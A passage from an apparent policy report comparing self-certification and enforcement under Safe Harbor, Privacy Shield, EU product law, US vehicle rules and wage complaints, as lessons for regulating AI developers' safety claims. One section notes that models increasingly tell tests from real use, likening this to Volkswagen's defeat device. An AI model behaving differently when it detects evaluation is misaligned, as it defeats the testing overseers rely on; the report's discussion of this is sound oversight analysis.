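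Galexia also counted companies that falsely claimed to be members. It found 206 in 2008, and Connolly reported 331 in 2010 and 427 in September 2013. Some had never joined, while others had let their certification lapse. They included household names with hundreds of millions of customers. More than a quarter had links with a privacy-seal scheme, and over 10% displayed the Commerce Department's own Safe Harbor mark or logo.

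Connolly told the Parliament that one in seven public claims of membership was a lie, and that the level had persisted for years. The European Commission, using Galexia's work, put the share at about 10%. Membership grew from 1,109 to 3,246 between 2008 and 2013. If every current member publicly claimed membership, false claims fell from about 16% to about 12% of all claims, even though their number doubled. These figures are probably minimums, because companies that never joined appear on no list, so researchers can only find them by coming across their websites.

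### The FTC's 39 Safe Harbor cases

The FTC brought its first Safe Harbor cases in 2009, nine years after the scheme began. In a February 2016 letter to the EU's justice commissioner, FTC chairwoman Edith Ramirez gave a final total of 39 cases, 36 concerning false claims of certification and three concerning the privacy principles (Ramirez, 2016). The figures for the last period are her totals minus the early cases, which the Commission's review lists by year.

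| Period | False or lapsed membership | Breach of the principles |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 7 | 0 |
| 2010 | 0 | 0 |
| 2011 | 0 | 2 (Google, Facebook) |
| 2012 | 0 | 1 (Myspace) |
| After the Commission's November 2013 review, to February 2016 | 29 | 0 |
| Total | 36 | 3 |

Both waves of membership cases came after outsiders had published or sent in evidence. Six of the seven cases from 2009 followed Galexia's first study, and Connolly credits the study in part, but the law firm Foley & Lardner called the FTC's reasons unclear in *FTC Obtains Consent Orders Against Companies Claiming to Be Safe Harbor Certified*. In October 2013 the FTC said it had recently received a complaint from a European consumer advocate alleging a large number of violations, and that it had opened numerous investigations. The European Commission published its critical review the following month, so the later cases may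 have had several causes.

Membership cases are the most common because they are easy to prove. An FTC lawyer saves a copy of the company's website and looks the company up on the Commerce Department's list. If the website claims a current certification and the list shows none, the claim is false. The lawyer doesn't need to question an engineer or obtain internal records. The claim is also express, so the FTC can presume that it matters to consumers.

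The same method worked under Privacy Shield. According to the FTC, SecurTest, a background-screening company in Florida, began an application in September 2017 but never finished it. Its privacy policy said until July 2018 that it had certified to the Commerce Department. SecurTest settled by agreeing not to misrepresent its participation in such programmes. FTC staff also wrote to 13 companies that still claimed to belong to the defunct Safe Harbor programme, and all 13 removed the claims.

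A breach of the principles is much harder to prove. To show that the Ohio company used the shoe retailer's records for an undisclosed purpose, the FTC would need to know why the company collected them, what it told people and what its staff later did with them. Most of that evidence would be on the company's computers.

A company that falsely claims membership may do less harm than a certified company that ignores the principles, since it might have forgotten to renew but still protect its data carefully. There is a good argument for policing the list anyway, because European companies relied on it when they decided where to send data. The FTC told the European Commission in 2013 that a missing registration would not excuse a company from the privacy promises in its policy. If the company broke those promises too, the FTC could pursue both breaches.

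The FTC acted on only a small fraction of the false claims it could easily have proved. It brought 36 membership cases over the life of Safe Harbor, whereas Galexia found 427 false claims at a single point in 2013. Connolly complained that giving the lists to the FTC and Commerce had made little difference, and that the companies chosen in 2009 were small and faced no real sanction. Making false claims easy to prove helps only if the agency also has the staff and the inclination to pursue them.

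Connolly was particularly bothered by the 2009 case against Directors Desk, which had let its membership lapse and had also failed to tell consumers which complaint body it used. That body was the American Arbitration Association, which then charged $4,000 just to file a privacy complaint. The FTC acted on the lapsed membership but not on the missing information, even though Galexia's *FTC enforcement against false Safe Harbor claims* (2010) records that Connolly had raised the point during the public comment period. The breach was visible on the company's website, so difficulty of proof does not explain why the FTC left it out.

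For AI developers, the closest equivalent of a membership case would be falsely claiming to have signed the EU's Code of Practice. Larkmoor's skipped test is more like a breach of the other six principles.

### Cases about the principles themselves

The FTC did enforce the substance of Safe Harbor against three very large companies. It alleged that Google had used information from people's Gmail accounts to launch a social network, Buzz, without giving them the notice and choice that the principles required. It accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then making it public. It also alleged that Myspace had given advertisers a number they could use to look up a user's profile, despite promising not to share such information without permission.

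Ramirez explains that all three companies accepted 20-year orders. They had to run comprehensive privacy programmes, submit to regular independent assessments and send the results to the FTC. The orders also banned them from misrepresenting their privacy practices. Breaking an FTC order carries civil penalties, and in 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle allegations that it had broken its order.

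At least one similar case arose under Privacy Shield. In 2021 Flo Health, which makes a period-tracking app, settled FTC allegations that it had shared users' health information with companies including Facebook and Google after promising to keep it private. The complaint also alleged that Flo had violated the Privacy Shield principles.

In all four cases, outsiders could see at least part of what had gone wrong. Buzz users could see their contacts on public profiles, and researchers could observe the data that a website or app sent to advertisers. The FTC still had to investigate, but it had some visible evidence to start from.

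Ramirez defended the FTC's record mainly by pointing out that it did not rely only on complaints to find cases. When no complaints arrived, the agency decided to look for Safe Harbor violations in every privacy and data security investigation it opened, which she described as proactive enforcement. The FTC also conducted many more investigations than it made public, and closed many of them because staff found no apparent violation. These investigations are confidential, so the number of published cases understates the agency's work.

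She also argued that the orders against Google, Facebook and Myspace helped to protect over a billion people, hundreds of millions of them in Europe. This is a fair objection to judging the three orders only by their share of the 39 cases, since the Google order alone may well have protected more Europeans than all 36 membership cases combined.

Her description of the enforcement as proactive is only partly convincing. The FTC added a Safe Harbor question to investigations it had opened for other reasons, so a certified company that gave it no other reason to investigate could go unexamined indefinitely. According to ZwillGen, the Commission recommended that authorities investigate a certain percentage of companies after certification or renewal, without waiting for a complaint, to see whether they followed their policies. Under that system, authorities might have investigated the Ohio company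 simply because it was selected.

According to *European Commission's Safe Harbor Report Released* (Jerome, 2013), the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, considered the Commission's criticism of Safe Harbor largely misplaced. The forum's co-chair, Christopher Wolf, thought the Commission's analysis showed no significant deficiencies in the scheme and that the Commission's main concern was government surveillance, which Safe Harbor could not address. He understated the deficiencies, given the Commission's findings on false claims, but he was right that surveillance would decide the scheme's future.

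Privacy Shield addressed some of the complaints about enforcement. According to Ramirez, Commerce would send questionnaires to participants and look harder for false claims, and the FTC would create a standard process for European referrals. Companies can make more detailed promises when they answer a questionnaire, but their answers are still self-attestation.

### Why the Court of Justice struck down two schemes

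In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, revealed that American agencies had access to large amounts of data held by technology companies. Schrems, then a law student, complained to the Irish data protection authority about Facebook's transfers to the United States. The authority declined to investigate. He challenged the refusal, and the case reached the Court of Justice.

In *Schrems I* (2015), the Court ruled that a national authority must be able to examine a complaint about a data transfer even if the Commission has declared the destination's data protection adequate. It also declared the Safe Harbor decision invalid, because American national security requirements took priority over the principles and the Commission had not shown that US law kept surveillance within limits or gave Europeans a remedy in court. The Court did not consider whether the principles were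 good enough.

In its judgment, the Court accepted that a country could rely on self-certification, but only if it had effective ways to detect violations and punish them in practice. That standard would have been hard to meet for a scheme in which Commerce never fully evaluated members' conduct. The Court annulled the decision on other grounds, so it did not have to rule on whether the FTC's record met the standard.

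*Schrems II* (2020) invalidated Privacy Shield for similar reasons. The Court found that US surveillance programmes went beyond what was strictly necessary, and that the ombudsperson the US had appointed to handle Europeans' complaints about intelligence agencies was not sufficiently independent and could not bind those agencies. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) attributes both annulments to surveillance practices that failed to meet European standards for privacy and redress.

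Weak enforcement against companies therefore does not explain the collapse of the two schemes. The FTC has no authority over national security agencies, so both schemes would probably have fallen even if it had prosecuted every false certification since 2000.

### The present framework and its challengers

The Data Privacy Framework kept the basic commercial arrangement but changed the rules on surveillance. *Third Time's the Charm?* (Satish, 2026) explains that an executive order limits intelligence agencies' access to data and that the new Data Protection Review Court can give Europeans a binding remedy. noyb objects that this "court" is part of the executive branch and that a president can change the order at any time.

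Companies have continued to join, and more than 3,700 participated in November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026). Alex Greenstein, who runs the framework at the Commerce Department, told a conference that month that a complaint must pass through several stages before it reaches the FTC. The company responds first, then the complaint body it has named, and binding arbitration is also available. He thought a case would get that far only if the company had admitted "some fairly serious malfeasance."

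Greenstein meant this as reassurance, and the earlier stages may resolve many disputes. But they also mean that the FTC will hear about few violations through individual complaints. When the Commission first reviewed the framework in 2024, it concluded that the United States had put the necessary structures in place. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, pointed to the low number of complaints that year and urged American authorities to monitor whether companies followed the substance of the principles. The Commission had made a similar request in 2013.

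Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, brought the court challenge that is now pending. He asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework, arguing that the review court lacked independence and that American agencies still collected data in bulk without prior authorisation. The General Court dismissed his action on 3 September 2025 (Allioui, 2025, *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*). It judged the situation as of July 2023, when the Commission adopted its decision, so it did not consider later events in Washington.

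In January 2025 the administration removed three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Satish notes that this left the five-seat board without a quorum and disrupted its annual review of how the framework handles complaints about surveillance. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice in October 2025. Scott (2026) reported in *The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying* that judges would hear the case at the end of 2026 at the earliest, and in November Latombe was still waiting for a ruling.

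A US Supreme Court decision has since put the FTC's role in dispute. Federal law had allowed a president to remove an FTC commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Court held that this protection was unconstitutional, so a president may now dismiss commissioners at will. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions For EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) notes that the European Commission had cited this protection when it approved the framework.

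noyb considers the framework finished. EU treaty law requires an independent authority to oversee data protection, a country with adequate protection must offer something essentially equivalent, and the Commission's decision relies on the FTC 259 times. The European Data Protection Board was more cautious. Hunton's *EDPB Calls for Review of EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2026) describes a letter of 31 July in which the board asked the Commission to examine closely whether the ruling affects the framework's validity.

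Officials on both sides have defended the arrangement. Greenstein told the conference that the FTC still has authority to police companies' public commitments. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said that the ruling mainly concerns the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data, and that the Commission was still assessing it with American officials.

The FTC has the same legal powers as before, but it is less clear whether it will use them against a company that the president favours, now that he can dismiss the commissioners who decide. Mondaq expects FTC policy to follow presidential priorities more closely, including in its choice of cases and settlements. The same uncertainty applies to a deception case against an AI developer. Outsiders may have trouble noticing if the FTC becomes less independent, since it keeps most of its investigations confidential.

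Schrems told an interviewer in August 2026 that his legal team was drafting a new challenge based on the *Slaughter* ruling, but he had not filed it by November, according to Duball. Companies can keep certifying themselves and transferring data under the framework unless the Commission withdraws its decision or a court annuls it.

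## Manufacturers' declarations of conformity and market inspection

Product safety law in the European Union also relies on companies to vouch for their own products. A firm that makes Christmas lights decides that they are safe, signs a document saying so and starts selling them without asking any authority. But unlike the officials who ran Safe Harbor, product inspectors can buy the lights in a shop and have them tested in a laboratory.

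### How a manufacturer certifies its own product

EU product laws share a template, the New Legislative Framework. *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, describes it as a set of standard provisions from 2008, including procedures for assessing conformity, that lawmakers apply to each product law.

The manufacturer of the Christmas lights first works out which laws apply. Lights that plug into a wall socket fall under the Low Voltage Directive, which requires in general terms that electrical equipment must not endanger people, domestic animals or property. The manufacturer then carries out a risk assessment by listing what could go wrong, such as a child pulling a wire loose or a bulb breaking and exposing live metal.

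The directive leaves details such as how firmly a wire must be attached to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Manufacturers don't have to follow these standards, but a product that meets the relevant one is presumed to conform to the directive. A manufacturer that uses its own method has to show that the result is just as safe, so most follow the standard.

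After testing the lights, the manufacturer compiles a technical file with the drawings, the risk assessment, the standards it used and the test reports. It then signs the declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for the claim, and puts the letters "CE" on the product. For Christmas lights, the CE mark means only that the manufacturer says they comply, though many shoppers take it for an official seal of approval. The manufacturer generally has to keep the file and the declaration for ten years.

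More dangerous products need an outside assessor, which EU law calls a notified body.

| Product | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Christmas lights, kettles | The manufacturer |
| Toys | The manufacturer, if harmonised standards cover all the risks and it follows them fully; otherwise a notified body |
| Protective equipment | The manufacturer for gardening gloves; a notified body for respirators |
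| Medical devices | The manufacturer for a basic wheelchair; a notified body for a pacemaker |
| Gas boilers | A notified body |

The rule for toys gives manufacturers a reason to follow published standards, because a company that does so avoids the cost of an outside examination.

### What inspectors can do

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019) sets the rules for market surveillance. Each member state appoints authorities to check products, and they must choose what to check according to risk. They consider the hazards of a type of product, the company's record, customs officers' observations, and complaints. A complaint is one of several reasons to inspect, and authorities can also open investigations on their own initiative.

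Suppose an inspector wants to check a set of Christmas lights. She can buy them under a false name so that the seller can't send her a specially prepared set. She checks the labels and asks the company for its declaration of conformity and technical file. The company has to give her the documents and data she needs to judge compliance, as well as access to software built into the product. A laboratory tests the wires by pulling on them. Authorities can also enter business premises unannounced and take products apart to see how they work.

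If the lights fail, the authority tells the company to fix the problem by a deadline. Except in urgent cases, the company gets at least ten working days to respond before the authority issues an order. The authority can order a withdrawal, which stops further sales, or a recall, which aims to get the lights back from people who have bought them. Authorities in other member states must then presume that the lights break the rules unless their own investigation shows otherwise.

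Imports are harder to police because the manufacturer may be in a country where EU inspectors have no powers. For many products, the EU therefore requires a company or representative inside the EU to keep the declaration available and produce the technical file on request. Nobody checks the representative's address before the goods go on sale, and foreign sellers have often invented one, according to *European Product Act*, a statement by the German online retailers' association bevh.

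### What inspections find

The European Commission's *CASP 2024 Final Report* covers a joint campaign in which authorities from 25 countries collected 656 products and sent them to accredited laboratories. Just over half failed the tests. Of 87 sets of decorative lights, 42 failed, 29 of them on the clause about wiring. Another six sets passed the laboratory tests but had missing or incorrect information, such as the manufacturer's address or a warning about electric shocks.

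Other official campaigns found similar or higher failure rates. *Electronic products tested for hazardous substances* describes checks on small electronic goods by authorities in 13 countries. Britain has largely kept the EU approach since leaving the bloc, and its Office for Product Safety and Standards reports in *Product Safety Testing Sampling Protocol Programme* on products that local officials bought and had tested in 2024–25.

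| Products | Number checked | Failed laboratory tests | Failed tests or labelling checks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby soothers | 81 | 25% | 31% | European Commission |
| Soother holders | 64 | 72% | 72% | European Commission |
| High chairs | 60 | 40% | 83% | European Commission |
| Decorative lights | 87 | 48% | 55% | European Commission |
| Small electronics | 173 | – | 53% | *Electronic products tested for hazardous substances* |
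| Mixed consumer goods, UK | 583 | – | 80% | Office for Product Safety and Standards |

Inspectors look for bad products, so these figures do not mean that half of all products in European shops break the law. The Office for Product Safety and Standards says local officials usually pick items that have already raised safety concerns, and warns against using its results to estimate national compliance. The European Commission likewise says its results do not give a statistically robust picture of the EU market.

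An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Shops in one country sell 1,000 kinds of Christmas lights, of which 50 are dangerous. Inspectors have the money to test only 60, so they choose cheap ones with suspicious labels, and 30 fail. They report a failure rate of 50%, although only 5% of the kinds on sale are dangerous. A random sample of 60 would have given a better estimate of that rate. But the inspectors still spent their money well, because a random sample would have found only about three dangerous kinds to take off the shelves.

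Failure rates also depend on what counts as a failure. Most of the high chairs failed once authorities checked the warnings and instructions, but fewer than half failed in the laboratory, and authorities rated 11 of the 60 as a serious risk. The rate can also be much lower when the criterion is narrower. Koester's *EU Inspections Reveal Widespread Non-Compliance in Imports* describes a project with 2,603 inspections in 29 countries, in which 16% of the tested consumer goods contained restricted substances above the legal limit.

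Some companies fail to produce an adequate declaration of conformity, even though it is the easiest part of the process to get right, since the manufacturer writes it. *Safety of toy books and puzzles and other paper/cardboard toys*, from AGES, Austria's health and food safety agency, found that the declaration was missing or inadequate for 15 of 62 toys.

### Too few checks and a plan for reform

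Inspectors check very few of the products people buy. Ashton reports that authorities checked 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, or about 46,000 across the EU, up from 82 per million the year before. Customs officers checked 82 of every million imports in 2024, down from 203 per million in 2022. The rate fell because the number of low-value consignments entering the EU more than tripled over those two years, to about 4.6 billion.

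In spring 2025, authorities examined toys and small electronic devices from four large online marketplaces and found that 55% broke the rules. In laboratory testing, 84% of products were dangerous, though this figure presumably covers only the items suspicious enough to send to a laboratory.

The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026) reports on a check of nearly 1,700 online listings for childcare and gym products. About 91% of the marketplaces had registered with the EU's product alert system and named a contact for authorities, up from 53% a year earlier, but 42% of the listings lacked required safety information.

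The European Commission has been preparing a reform called the European Product Act, which would revise the New Legislative Framework, the rules on standards and the market surveillance regulation. The Commission says that an evaluation of the framework found inconsistent conformity checks, among other problems. In September 2026, Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026) described a draft that would make online marketplaces liable, introduce a market surveillance fee and centralise enforcement. The association bevh said the leaked draft would let the Commission itself investigate doubtful products from outside the EU. It welcomed this but wanted authorities to check EU representatives before goods go on sale, whereas the draft only required representatives to show proof of liability insurance on request.

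*Konec jedovatých hraček*, a report in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny, said the Commission intended to present the package within weeks. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on it, so the 2019 regulation is likely to remain in force for some time. None of the published accounts suggests that the Commission wants to abolish manufacturers' declarations. According to Ashton, the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU's institutions, concluded in April 2026 that the problems lay in enforcement, not in the rules.

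### American cars

The United States also lets carmakers certify their own vehicles. The manufacturer attaches a label to each car stating that it meets the federal motor vehicle safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes these standards but does not approve cars before sale, whereas in Europe a public authority must first approve each new type of car.

Many of the standards set exact limits. After a crash test, for example, a car may leak no more than 28 grams of fuel before it stops moving and no more than 142 grams over the next five minutes. The standard also describes how NHTSA will run the crash. A manufacturer may rely on other evidence, such as a computer simulation, but it must take reasonable care, and the car must still pass if NHTSA tests it.

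NHTSA buys new cars from ordinary dealers and sends them to laboratories for testing. If a car fails, the agency asks the manufacturer for the evidence behind its certification, and a confirmed failure normally leads to a recall at the manufacturer's expense. The agency can test only some models against some standards each year. It also depends heavily on complaints to find defects that no standard covers.

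The American system for vehicles shows that self-certification can work for a product whose failures can kill people, when helped by very specific standards and a regulator that can crash-test the product.

### How outsiders caught Volkswagen

Emissions follow a different procedure from crash safety. A carmaker needs a certificate from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it may sell a model, but it runs most of the tests itself and submits the results. The EPA repeats some of them in its own laboratory. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed these tests starting with the 2009 model year.

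In 2013, engineers at West Virginia University fitted three diesel cars with portable emissions-measuring equipment and drove them on ordinary roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, paid for the study, hoping to show European regulators that diesel cars could run cleanly under America's stricter limits.

Two of the three cars were Volkswagens. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and the other 5 to 20 times. Both had met the limit on rollers in the California air regulator's laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road as well.

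The engineers published their results in May 2014 and did not accuse Volkswagen of cheating. When the EPA and the California regulator asked for an explanation, the company blamed technical issues and recalled cars for a software update, which did not solve the problem. The regulators then refused to approve its 2016 diesels without a proper explanation. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its software recognised official tests, using signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and fully switched on the emission controls only during those tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

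The official tests missed the cheating because they followed a fixed procedure that Volkswagen's engineers knew in advance. Drivers had little reason to complain, since the cars ran well and nitrogen oxides are invisible at the concentrations in a car's exhaust. The university engineers could obtain the cars and compare their emissions with a published limit, so they did not need a complaint, an insider or legal powers. They still found the cheating partly by luck, several years after the cars went on sale.

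### Three advantages over privacy certification

A product inspector tests against a measurable standard. A wire either withstands the required pull or comes loose, and a laboratory in another country can repeat the test. Safe Harbor's principles were much less exact, so two honest reviewers could easily disagree about whether a company had done enough.

She can also buy the lights and test them in her laboratory. They are the same as those in people's homes, so she can learn a great deal about them without the manufacturer's help. The Ohio company's customers could not test its data handling this way.

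The manufacturer must keep a technical file and produce it on demand. If the file is missing, the inspector has found a breach before knowing whether the product is dangerous. Under Safe Harbor, by contrast, the Commerce Department took companies' word that they followed their policies.

Each advantage makes up for weaknesses in the others. Volkswagen's paperwork was misleading, but testing the cars revealed the deception. A sample of safe lights bought in December would be less useful if the manufacturer had switched to cheaper wire by January, but the file might show the change, or the inspector could buy a second set.

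### Self-assessment under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses the same model for "high-risk" AI systems. Some are safety components of products that already need an outside assessor, such as certain medical devices. Others are for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement.

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, would follow the internal control procedure in Annex VI of the EU AI Act, which involves no outside body. The company checks its quality management system against the Act's requirements, and its technical documentation against the rules on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. It also confirms that the software's design process and its plans for monitoring the software after sale match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds a CE mark and registers the system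 in an EU database.

For nearly all the uses in Annex III, providers assess their own systems. The main exception is biometric systems, such as remote facial recognition. Providers may assess these themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise a notified body must do the assessment, much as it must for a toy manufacturer that departs from the standards. AI in a medical device goes through the usual assessment for medical devices.

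Article 6 of the Act also lets a provider decide that a system listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human decision. A program that only converts CVs into a common format would probably qualify, but one that profiles applicants would not, because the Act always treats Annex III systems that profile people as high-risk.

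A company's own decision that the rules don't apply to its system is a second layer of self-attestation, and arguably the riskier one. A company that wrongly declares its software compliant should at least have a full technical file for an inspector to read, but one that wrongly decides it is exempt may never write that file. It must still document its reasons before putting the system on the market and give them to the authorities on request. The Act's 2024 text also requires it to register the system, which gives inspectors a list of companies that have exempted themselves. Authorities can overrule the decision and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

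The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. There are therefore no inspection results to show how honestly providers assess themselves.

### What carries over to AI models

Annex VI would not cover Larkmoor's claim that it followed its safety framework. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which the EU's AI Office enforces with its own powers. These models do not carry a CE mark by themselves. A lawmaker could still try to give AI inspectors the advantages that product inspectors have.

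A measurable standard is the hardest part of market inspection to transfer to AI. The Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, without giving a figure. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the details, and delays in writing them were a main reason for postponing the duties. An inspector could measure how often the hiring software ranks equally qualified men and women differently, but somebody must decide how large a difference is acceptable. The thresholds in safety frameworks are vaguer still. No laboratory has an agreed measure of whether a model can "meaningfully" help a novice create a biological threat.

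AI testing also shares the weakness that Volkswagen exploited. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to do this, whereas a model may learn to do it without its developers intending it. The West Virginia engineers avoided the problem by driving on real roads. An inspector could test a model on tasks that resemble everyday use, but she can't safely watch someone try to make a real biological weapon.

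Testing samples works only partly for AI models. An inspector can open an account under a false name and question Larkmoor's model like any other customer. But the company can change the model overnight, and her results may no longer apply. If the model refuses a dangerous question, she also can't easily tell whether it lacks the knowledge or a separate filter blocked the answer. Models that anyone can download are much more like physical products such as Christmas lights, because she can keep an exact copy and other laboratories can repeat her tests.

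The main question under product law is whether the lights are safe, which can be tested in a laboratory. Larkmoor, however, claimed that it had followed a procedure, so even a perfect sample would not settle the case against it. Testing its model might show that the model is good at biology, but not that the company skipped a test in April.

The inspector needs the file for that. This advantage carries over best to software, because software companies can keep records as easily as manufacturers of lights can. A law could require Larkmoor to record which version of the model it tested, when it tested it and who approved the release. Failing to have a test record for the released version could itself be a breach.

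The file matters even more for models that a company uses only internally. The European Union defines making a product available as supplying it for distribution, consumption or use in the course of a commercial activity. If only Larkmoor's own researchers use a model, to write code or design the next one, the company hasn't supplied it to anyone. The AI Act also covers high-risk systems that a company puts into service for its own use, so an employer that builds its own hiring software is covered even if it doesn't sell it. But the duties for general-purpose models depend mainly on placing them on the market, and the Act largely exempts research and development before that point. California's SB 53 comes closer to covering models used only internally, because the frameworks it requires must address internal use.

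An inspector who suspects that a manufacturer's file on its Christmas lights is false can cut open the cable. But she can't buy an AI model that Larkmoor doesn't sell, and outside researchers can't borrow one as they might borrow a car. She has to rely on the company's records or ask it for access to the model.

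## What complaints bring to light and what they miss

Regulators of privacy promises and safety frameworks can't buy the evidence in a shop, as product inspectors can, so they rely much more on other people to tell them where to look. Relying on them saves public money, and it works well when the people who know about a breach have good reasons to report it.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

The best-known defence of relying on complaints comes from research on how the US Congress supervises federal agencies. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) argued that the many observers who thought Congress neglected this job had noticed only one of two kinds of oversight.

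In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of agencies' actions on its own initiative to find and discourage violations. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) gives annual budget hearings as an example. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine agencies' decisions, accuse them of violating Congress's goals and seek a remedy. The manual's example is from 2014, when Congress investigated and passed a law after CNN and an inspector general reported that veterans had died while waiting for care.

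*Introduction to the American Political Process* (Magazinnik, 2020), a set of MIT lecture slides, summarises the case for fire alarms. Patrols take a lot of time and money, because someone must read the documents, commission the studies and hold the hearings. With fire alarms, interest groups bear most of that burden. Members of Congress can also concentrate on problems their voters care about and take credit for solving them. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that Congress was supervising the agencies after all, while spending very little of its own time and money.

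But Congress first has to give people the means to raise an alarm, which Magazinnik lists as access to information, the ability to challenge decisions in court and help with organising. A trade association can object to a new rule because the agency has to publish it and the association pays lawyers to read new rules. A regulator that only opens an inbox for complaints provides much less than McCubbins and Schwartz had in mind.

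Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, examined whether legislators can trust the people who raise the alarm about an agency. A legislator can learn what an agency is doing by looking for herself, asking the agency or asking a knowledgeable third party. Looking takes a lot of time, the agency may prefer to keep quiet, and the third party may mislead her for reasons of its own. Lupia and McCubbins argue that she therefore needs to know something about her informants' motives. A regulator of AI developers has the same three options, in the form of inspections, self-attestation and complaints.

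A complaint depends on four conditions. Somebody outside the regulator must be harmed by the breach or know about it. That person must realise what has happened, be able to tell that it breaks a rule, and expect to gain more than she loses by reporting it. A tenant whose landlord turns off the heating easily meets the first three. She is cold, she knows why, and her lease requires the landlord to provide heat. She will probably complain unless she fears eviction.

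### What workers report

Wage law looks like a favourable case for complaints, because victims have pay slips and can usually count their own hours. In *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints*, Weil, Costa and Schneider (2026) surveyed American retail and food service workers about violations and how they responded. They found that 38% had experienced a violation. Only 26.5% of those workers complained, mostly to management, and 1.4% reported the problem to a state or federal agency.

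Out of 1,000 such workers, about 380 had a violation to report, about 100 complained to somebody and about five told the government. Weil and colleagues attribute the gap to fear of retaliation. Unionised workers were eight times as likely to complain to the government, although workers willing to complain may also be more willing to join a union.

Underreporting would matter less if it were equally common in every industry, because a regulator could still send inspectors to the industries with the most complaints. In their 2005 article "Why Complain?", David Weil and Amanda Pyles compared complaint rates with estimated violation rates in each industry. They found little overlap between the industries with the most complaints and those with the most violations, according to *A Roadmap for Strategic Enforcement* (Galvin, Round and Fine, 2020). *Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap under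 U.S. Workplace Policies*, a related article on wage and safety law, also reports that actual compliance explained a relatively small part of the differences in complaints.

Galvin and colleagues repeated the exercise for San Francisco's minimum wage. They took the complaints that the city's labour office received from 2005 to 2018 and used a federal household survey to estimate how many workers were underpaid.

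| Industry | Complaints per 10,000 workers | Estimated violations per 10,000 workers | Estimated violations per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private households | 4 | 5,098 | 1,327 |
| Social assistance | 2 | 1,524 | 811 |
| Food manufacturing | 5 | 1,471 | 293 |
| Construction | 14 | 677 | 49 |
| Restaurants and bars | 80 | 2,392 | 30 |
| Repair and maintenance | 27 | 526 | 19 |

Complaints were of some use as a guide. Restaurants and bars had the highest complaint rate in the city and one of the highest violation rates, so an inspector who followed the complaints there would have found many violations. But she would also have visited repair shops far more often than private homes, where employers underpaid about half of the nannies, cleaners and other staff. Because a nanny works alone, her employer would know who had complained.

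The ratios are rough. Galvin and colleagues think the survey understates violations, and an unknown number of workers complained to state or federal agencies instead of the city. Neither problem seems large enough to explain why there were 19 violations for each complaint among repair workers and more than 1,300 among household workers.

*Improving Workplace Conditions through Strategic Enforcement* (Weil, 2010), a report to the US Department of Labor, says that workers in the worst industries are often the most reluctant to complain, because some fear for their immigration status or their jobs and others don't know their rights. *Compliance and the Complaint Gap* (Schneider, Kuhlman and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 980 workers at 98 of California's largest service firms, adds that such workers often have no union or other advocate. Industries where workers are unlikely to come forward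 look the most compliant to a regulator that waits for complaints. Weil advised the department to give those industries priority.

Even when a worker complains, the government may not pursue the case. GAO's *Fair Labor Standards Act*, a review by Congress's audit office, found that the Labor Department declined to pursue about 20% of wage complaints from 2014 to 2019. The rate varied widely by region, and the department did not systematically track its reasons for declining. Some of those complaints were presumably baseless or outside the law, but without systematic records of the reasons, it is unclear how many.

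### What happens when inspectors choose at random

The alternative is proactive enforcement. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 workplaces that California had randomly chosen for safety inspections with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Because the selection was random, later differences between the groups are unlikely to reflect how careful the employers already were.

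Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and injury costs fell by 26%. Both estimates are imprecise, with plausible ranges of about 2% to 18% for injury rates and about 8% to 51% for costs. Levine and colleagues found no evidence that inspections reduced employment, sales, credit ratings or a firm's chance of survival. Levine (2012) told a House of Representatives committee that such inspections save employers billions of dollars a year.

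The experiment compared random inspections with no random inspection, so it can't show whether inspectors would have prevented more injuries by following up complaints. It does show that inspectors can do considerable good at workplaces chosen at random, which weakens the objection that patrols are mostly a waste of time.

Inspectors can also use injury data to choose which workplaces to visit. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a federal programme that picks workplaces with two to four times the average American injury rate. This is still proactive enforcement, but it needs a figure that shows where the problems are. There is no comparable figure for AI developers, because a company that skips a safety test on an AI model may injure nobody for years.

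### Four complaints from 200 breaches

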